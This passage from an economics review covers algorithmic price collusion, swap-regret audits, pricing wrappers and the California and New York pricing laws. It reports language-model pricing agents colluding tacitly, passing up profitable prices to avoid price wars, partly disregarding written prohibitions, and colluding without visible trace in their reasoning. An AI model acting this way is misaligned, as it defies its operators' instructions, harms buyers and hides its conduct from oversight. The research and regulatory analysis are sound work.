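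Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not measure regret, but it can be estimated from figures they quote from the experiment they replicate, by Lin and colleagues. In that experiment, each of two firms paid 40 per unit to make one product and 50 to make the other, and each firm's cheaper product was the other's more expensive one. A product's price was 100 minus half its total output. Firms often settled near 80 units of their cheaper product and 5 of the other, which earned each about 1,438 a round. The best reply to the other firm's output was 57.5 units of the cheaper product and 10 of the other, which would have earned 1,703. Regret was therefore about 266 a round, or 18% of profit.

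Nearly all of this regret arose because the firms failed to optimise and made too much of the cheaper product. The price was 57.5, below the equilibrium price of 63.3 that buyers would have paid if both firms had competed without regret, so the division did not harm buyers through prices. A more profitable cartel, in which each firm made only 60 units of its cheaper product, would have raised the price to 70. It would also have failed the test, because each firm could have earned 200 more by making 20 units of the other product. A high regret therefore does not by itself show that buyers paid too much.

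### Choosing a strategy before play

The experiments described so far fixed each agent's set-up in advance. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) let each agent's owner choose a type of pretrained strategy, such as one that cooperates readily or one that is hard to exploit, and a rule for adapting it during a limited number of rounds. They simulated many pairings to estimate what each combination earns, then looked for choices that neither owner would want to change.

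When the sellers had equal costs, at least one such equilibrium had collusive outcomes for each kind of agent tested: Q-learning, upper confidence bound and language models. Language-model agents with a more collusive history before the game tended to keep colluding, or to resume colluding after a rival had exploited them. For Q-learning, unequal costs greatly reduced collusion once owners chose their strategies rationally.

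Luo and colleagues found no credible threats between the pretrained strategies, meaning punishments that would be in the punisher's own interest to carry out. Collusion could still be a sensible choice for an owner. They illustrate this with tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, to which the best long-run reply is to cooperate. High prices that rest on strategies of this kind would pass a test of whether the owner chose well but fail a test of external regret in the stage game. (The paper also reports a "regret", but it compares whole strategies, not single prices.)

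### Reasoning about the future

Language models write down reasons for their prices, and many of these concern the future. In the study by Bichler and colleagues, 94% of the record agents' notes discussed how the rival might react, price wars, keeping prices high or similar matters, compared with 34% of the summary agents' notes. The share was at least 96% when agents had a full history and could see the rival's prices, and at most 6% when they had a summarised history and could not. Some record agents turned down a price that would have earned more that day because they expected it to lower the rival's later prices.

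All the regret measures count such restraint as a mistake, but a prompt that puts long-run profit first calls for this kind of planning. Adding an instruction to compete may not be enough, since the warning and the written prohibition in these experiments worked only partly or hardly at all. It would be safer to use the model only for calibrated forecasts of the rival's price and have an ordinary program set the firm's own price, so that the model's reasoning about price wars no longer influences that price directly.

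The notes a model writes may not reveal the real cause of its decisions. Bichler and colleagues treat such notes as behaviour to check against prices, and cite work in which collusion left no visible trace in the models' reasoning. A regret test avoids this problem because it uses only actions and payoffs. The notes can still affect decisions, since GPT-4 agents raised their prices when Fish and colleagues changed the agents' notes.

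A model's expectations about the future can also be wrong. One record agent faced a simple rule that raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step after a period without one. The agent matched the rule's price until it reached 0.36, where each earned 130 a period. If the agent had charged 0.347 throughout, the rule would eventually have alternated between 0.347 and 0.36, and the agent would have earned an average of about 185 a period. The agent therefore had policy regret as well as external regret, so the way the rule would have responded to a different price does not justify the agent's choice.

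Another record agent kept returning to high prices against a full-feedback learning algorithm called coin betting, which priced one or two steps lower. After about 200 periods the agent stopped returning to high prices, and both prices fell to about 0.19. The algorithm earned 71% of the joint profit over the whole run.

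## Whether an outsider can check or enforce the criterion

A regulator could check a seller's pricing program for low swap regret by reading its code, testing it, or examining its trading record. Hartline and colleagues favour examining the trading record. A neural network's code reveals little about how it will behave. Tests can miss the conditions in which a program colludes, and a seller could deliberately hide those conditions, as Volkswagen hid its cars' real emissions. The audit they proposed in 2024 uses only data that the seller logs while trading, so the regulator needs neither the code nor the rivals' prices.

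### Auditing a seller's record

The audit has four steps.

1. In every round, the seller logs the price it charged, the amount it sold, and the probability its algorithm gave to each possible price.
2. The regulator estimates how much the seller would have sold at every other price.
3. It calculates swap regret for every cost the seller might plausibly have, and keeps the cost that gives the lowest figure.
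4. It adds a margin of error and compares the total with a limit.

The second step relies on the seller's random choices and uses the same correction as Exp3. If the seller sold $x^t$ in round $t$ at a price to which its algorithm had given probability $\pi^t(p)$, the estimated sales at each price are

$$\hat{x}^t(p)=\begin{cases}x^t/\pi^t(p) & \text{if the seller charged } p\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

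Each day's estimate is badly wrong, but the errors cancel over many days. Suppose a seller in the five-price market charges 6 with probability 80% and each of the other prices with probability 5%, while its rival always charges 6. When the seller charges 5, it makes the whole sale, which counts as $1/0.05 = 20$. This happens on about one day in 20, and the other days count as 0, so the average is close to the true figure of 1. The regulator needs the probabilities because they may change. If the seller charges 5 mainly when demand is high, a plain average over those days would overstate what it would have sold at 5 on other days.

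The table shows the third step for two possible costs. The last two columns give what the seller would have gained per day by replacing each price with 5.

| Price | Probability | Sales | Gain if the cost is 0 | Gain if the cost is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 5% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 80% | 1/2 | 1.60 | 0 |
| Swap regret | | | 1.90 | 0.30 |

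A seller with a cost of 4 earns 1 a day whether it shares the sale at a price of 6 or makes the whole sale at 5, so its only regret comes from experimenting with lower prices. If the regulator can rule out costs above 1, the seller's regret must be at least 1.50.

In the fourth step, the regulator chooses a target regret $\bar r$, and the seller passes if the estimate plus the margin is at most $2\bar r$. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most $\bar r$ will very probably pass, and one whose regret is at least $2\bar r$ even at the most favourable cost will very probably fail. The margin is large if the seller has hardly tried some of its prices, so the burden of proof is on the seller, and even a competitive seller will fail if it experiments too little. The regulator must also trust that the seller really drew its prices from the logged probabilities, which Hartline and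 colleagues think cryptography could prove.

The audit assesses one run of an algorithm, not the algorithm itself. A seller who tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one will pass if the competitive one comes up. Hartline and colleagues accept this consequence in their 2025 paper and show that no audit based only on observed data could avoid it.

### How much data the audit needs

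Hartline gives the number of rounds that the audit needs, leaving out constants, as

$$n = O\!\left(\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{\alpha\,\bar r}\right)^{2}\log\frac{k}{\delta}\right)$$

for $k$ prices, a highest price of $\bar p$, a probability of at least $\alpha$ for every price, a target regret of $\bar r$ and a failure probability of $\delta$. With 10 prices, a highest price of 1, a 1% chance for each price, a target of 0.05 and a failure probability of 5%, the inner bracket is 20,000 and the logarithm is about 5.3, which gives 2.1 billion rounds. With the constants from the 2024 theorem, the figure is 6.8 billion. At one price change every ten minutes, this would take about 129,000 years, although an agent can learn to have low swap regret in months.

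More exploration would shorten the audit, but it costs the seller money. If the seller charges each of 10 prices at random at least 1% of the time, its regret can rise by as much as 0.1, which is the level at which sellers are meant to fail. Cutting the minimum chance of each price to 0.25% limits the added regret to 0.025, but the theorem then requires about 107 billion rounds.

The true requirement is probably much lower. The proof allows for the largest possible error in every round, but a sale that counts 100 times over occurs in only about one round in 100. A proof based on the typical size of the errors should reduce the figure by a factor of roughly 100, to tens of millions of rounds. That would still take more than a thousand years at one price change every ten minutes. If each round were a single buyer and a million buyers arrived every day, it would take a few months, compared with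 18 years under the existing theorem. Hartline and colleagues say that their method best suits online markets with very frequent transactions, and they list reducing the data requirement as an open problem.

### Prices the seller never charges

The 2024 audit requires a seller to charge every price on the list from time to time. Some sellers have good reasons not to, such as a policy of charging 2.99 and never 3.00, or private information that a price would do badly. The 2025 version removes this requirement by making a worst-case assumption about any price the seller might not have charged in a given round.

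Sales cannot rise when the price does, so the regulator assumes that an unused price would have sold as much as the nearest lower price the seller used. If the seller used no lower price, the regulator assumes the highest possible sales. The swap regret calculated from these assumptions, called pessimistic regret, is the highest that is consistent with the data.

Suppose both sellers in the five-price market charge 2 every day. Both are behaving competitively, but the regulator can't confirm this from the record. A seller might have sold just as much at 6 and earned 3 a day instead of 1, so its pessimistic regret is 2. If the seller instead charges 3 on a random 5% of days, it sells nothing on those days, which shows that it would also have sold nothing at 4, 5 or 6. Its pessimistic regret is then only 0.05. The seller still has to experiment, but only with one well-chosen price.

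Any audit that reliably fails sellers with lasting swap regret must treat missing information in this way, so no such audit could pass more sellers in the long run. The data requirement has the same form as before, except that $\alpha$ is now the smallest probability among the prices in use. If this is 5%, the earlier example needs about 290 million rounds instead of 6.8 billion. Multiplicative weights never gives a price zero probability, so a developer who uses it would have to round very small probabilities down to zero to benefit.

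The 2025 paper also covers sellers that cannot supply their probabilities. If the algorithm changes slowly, the regulator can estimate them from how often the seller charged each price in the surrounding rounds. No test yet exists for whether an algorithm changes slowly enough.

### Costs the regulator does not know

Choosing the most favourable cost protects honest sellers with high costs, but it can also protect colluding sellers. Hartline and colleagues simulated two memoryless Q-learning sellers, with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, in the 2024 paper's market with differentiated products. In most of the 100 runs of a million rounds each, the sellers settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55.

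The audit estimated the first seller's regret at about 0.012 per round using its true cost of 0.1, and about 0.003 using an assumed cost of 0.3. With a limit of 0.006, the seller would fail if the regulator knew its true cost but pass if a cost of 0.3 were plausible.

The seller's profits explain why. With its rival charging 0.65, the seller earned about 0.169 a round by charging 0.60 and could have earned 0.175 by charging 0.50. If its cost had been 0.3, a price of 0.60 would have earned 0.102, more than either neighbouring price on the grid. The collusive price is therefore the best response for a seller with a higher cost. The program used the true cost throughout, so this happened without anyone lying about costs.

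The same simulation shows that a target of 0.05 is far too loose for this market. Even when calculated with the right cost, the seller's regret is 0.012, about a quarter of the target, so the seller would pass. To be confident of failing such a seller, the regulator would need a target of 0.006. In the example with 10 prices, that raises the number of rounds the theorem requires from 6.8 billion to about 470 billion. Regret is small here, as in Garra's experiments, because the products differ.

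Hartline and colleagues propose handling unknown costs by combining two approaches from US competition law. Under a per se rule, certain conduct is illegal whatever its effects, and failing the audit could count as such conduct. Under the rule of reason, a court examines the market in detail, and here it could do so to establish a realistic range of costs. If the seller bought its program from another company, the program could also log the cost that the seller entered. The audit assumes that the seller's cost stays the same, so it does not suit sellers whose costs change often.

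### Adding the guarantee to an existing program

The economists Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner propose requiring low regret from the start. A firm could keep any pricing program but would have to run it inside a second program, called a pricing wrapper. The original program recommends a price, and the wrapper determines whether the firm charges it.

The wrapper keeps a separate account for each combination of cost $c$ and price $p$. Let $u_t$ be the firm's profit in round $t$. For every alternative price $p'$, the wrapper estimates

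$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t:\,c_t=c,\;p_t=p}\bigl(u_t(p')-u_t(p)\bigr)$$

and makes the same calculation with the recommended price in place of $p'$. The first set of figures is internal regret, calculated separately for each cost. The second is the regret for not following the recommendation. Known algorithms make all of them vanish, even if the firm sees only its own profits and has to experiment to estimate the rest.

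Suppose a rival in the five-price market charges 6 on a third of days and 2 on the others. If the original program correctly predicts the rival's price each day and recommends 5 against 6 and 2 against 2, following it earns 7/3 a day, while no fixed price earns more than 5/3. The wrapper therefore learns to follow the program. If the rival charges 6 every day and the program recommends 6 to avoid a price war, the wrapper learns to charge 5 instead, because 5 earns more. The same wrapper could work for a language model, and nobody would have to interpret the model's reasoning.

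The wrapper runs inside the firm and can use the firm's actual cost in each round, which avoids one difficulty of the audit. But a regulator would still have to check that the firm had installed it and was entering its costs honestly. Its guarantee holds only in the long run. Under bandit feedback, even an ordinary algorithm with 15 prices may need over a year to reach low swap regret, and the wrapper has to learn separately for each cost. It would also override a firm's decision to keep its price low to win regular customers. And if only one seller has a wrapper, prices can stay high for the reasons Arunachaleswaran and colleagues gave.

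### The information that learning creates

A rule requiring low swap regret might conflict with a rule against competing programs exchanging information. This concern motivated a July 2026 proof by Hartline and colleagues that learners with low swap regret cannot generally reach an information-value-free equilibrium, in which no player does better than it could by always playing some fixed action.

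The theorem concerns a learner with no swap regret that plays against a smooth learner. When one of two actions is better by a tiny amount, a smooth learner moves towards it gradually. Multiplicative weights, follow the perturbed leader and gradient ascent are all smooth learners, as are the Blum–Mansour versions of each. The theorem does not cover algorithms that guess a strategy, test it and then jump to another.

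In the proof, the smooth learner's gradual shift between actions changes the conditions the other player faces. With a suitably small difference in payoffs, multiplicative weights plays the worse action 50% of the time at the start, 27% halfway through and 12% at the end. The other player's best action can depend on this share, so a player with low swap regret has to change its own action as the share falls. Its actions are then correlated with the smooth learner's in a profitable way.

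In the theorem, "valuable information" means only this correlation. The programs exchange no messages and have no access to each other's data, and each learns only what its own actions would have earned.

Hartline and colleagues are right that banning every implicit exchange of information would also forbid useful learning, but the theorem does not show that competing sellers always create such information. The proof uses specially constructed games, which the paper acknowledges may not be typical. In the five-price market, two learners with low swap regret end up charging 2 nearly every day. A fixed price of 2 would have earned them just as much, so the information has no value in the long run.

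### What the California and New York laws prohibit

US courts do not punish high prices without an agreement between firms. One practical reason, which Judge Breyer gave in 1988 and the 2024 audit paper quotes, is that a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react to its prices. A swap-regret rule would come close to such an order, because it measures each price against what rivals actually charged. California's and New York's new laws on pricing algorithms keep the agreement requirement, though California's also bans coercion.

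California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026). It applies to a "common pricing algorithm", which the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16729* defines as any method that two or more persons use and that uses competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. The law prohibits two things:

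- using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a contract, combination or conspiracy to restrain trade;
- using or distributing one while coercing someone else to adopt the price or term it recommends.

New York's law covers only residential rents. According to the bill's summary (New York State Senate, 2025), it bans knowingly or recklessly facilitating an agreement between landlords not to compete, including by running or licensing software that performs a "coordinating function". Rosenberg & Estis' *Algorithmic Pricing* explains that landlords may not use software that collects information from other owners and combines it into recommendations on rents or other terms. They are liable if they know the software does this or are aware of a substantial risk that it does.

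The New York State Senate's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units*, the text of the New York law, defines an "algorithmic device" as one that performs a coordinating function. A landlord whose program learns only from the landlord's own lettings does not seem to be using one. HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025) makes the law sound broader, describing it as a ban on setting rents with AI-driven algorithmic programs.

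### How far the criticism reaches

Neither law's text supports describing it as a complete ban on algorithms, as Hartline and colleagues do in their 2026 paper. The table compares the laws with a swap-regret audit for two competing landlords.

| What the landlords do | California | New York | Swap-regret audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each runs its own Blum–Mansour program on its own data | Not a common algorithm | No coordinating function | Pass, with enough data |
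| Each runs its own Q-learning program on its own data, and rents end up high | Not a common algorithm | No coordinating function | Fail, if the target is strict and costs are known |
| They agree to use a program that pools their data and recommends high rents | Prohibited | Prohibited if they know or recklessly ignore what it does | Fail, unless the rents are an equilibrium or fit a plausible higher cost |

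The first row shows the kind of learning the theorem covers, and neither law forbids it. The second row is a more serious problem for the laws because it shows the kind of collusion that first made algorithmic pricing a concern.

The criticism fits an earlier draft of California's bill better. In April 2025, the bill defined a common pricing algorithm to include processes that used "substantially similar" data and performed a "substantially similar" function, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Two sellers that had independently installed multiplicative weights might have met that definition. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on Coercive Uses* (2025) reports that legislators also dropped a proposed ban on algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data. Hartline and colleagues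 also object to a federal bill, introduced in January 2025, that they say would ban all communication channels between algorithms. If they are right about its scope, their theorem is a strong argument against it.

Using independent learners still carries some legal risk in California. If a vendor sells the same program to two rivals and it takes each rival's public prices as an input, it is probably a common pricing algorithm, even if it implements Blum–Mansour faithfully. A plaintiff would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion. *AB 325 and SB 763*, by Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, describes the new law as lowering the pleading standard for conspiracy without changing what conduct is prohibited. A complaint must make a conspiracy plausible, but no longer has to include facts that tend to exclude independent action. Prices that move together could help make a conspiracy plausible.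 The theorem is useful here because it shows that independent learners can produce correlated behaviour without any agreement.

Hartline and colleagues recommend closer scrutiny of shared vendors and of data flows that combine competitors' sensitive information, and both laws already provide something close to this. They also want legal protection for algorithms that pass an audit. California's section does not include that protection, so a firm that used a common algorithm as part of a conspiracy would be liable no matter how low its regret was. If legislators added it, colluding sellers like those in the Q-learning simulation could also claim it whenever a higher cost was plausible.
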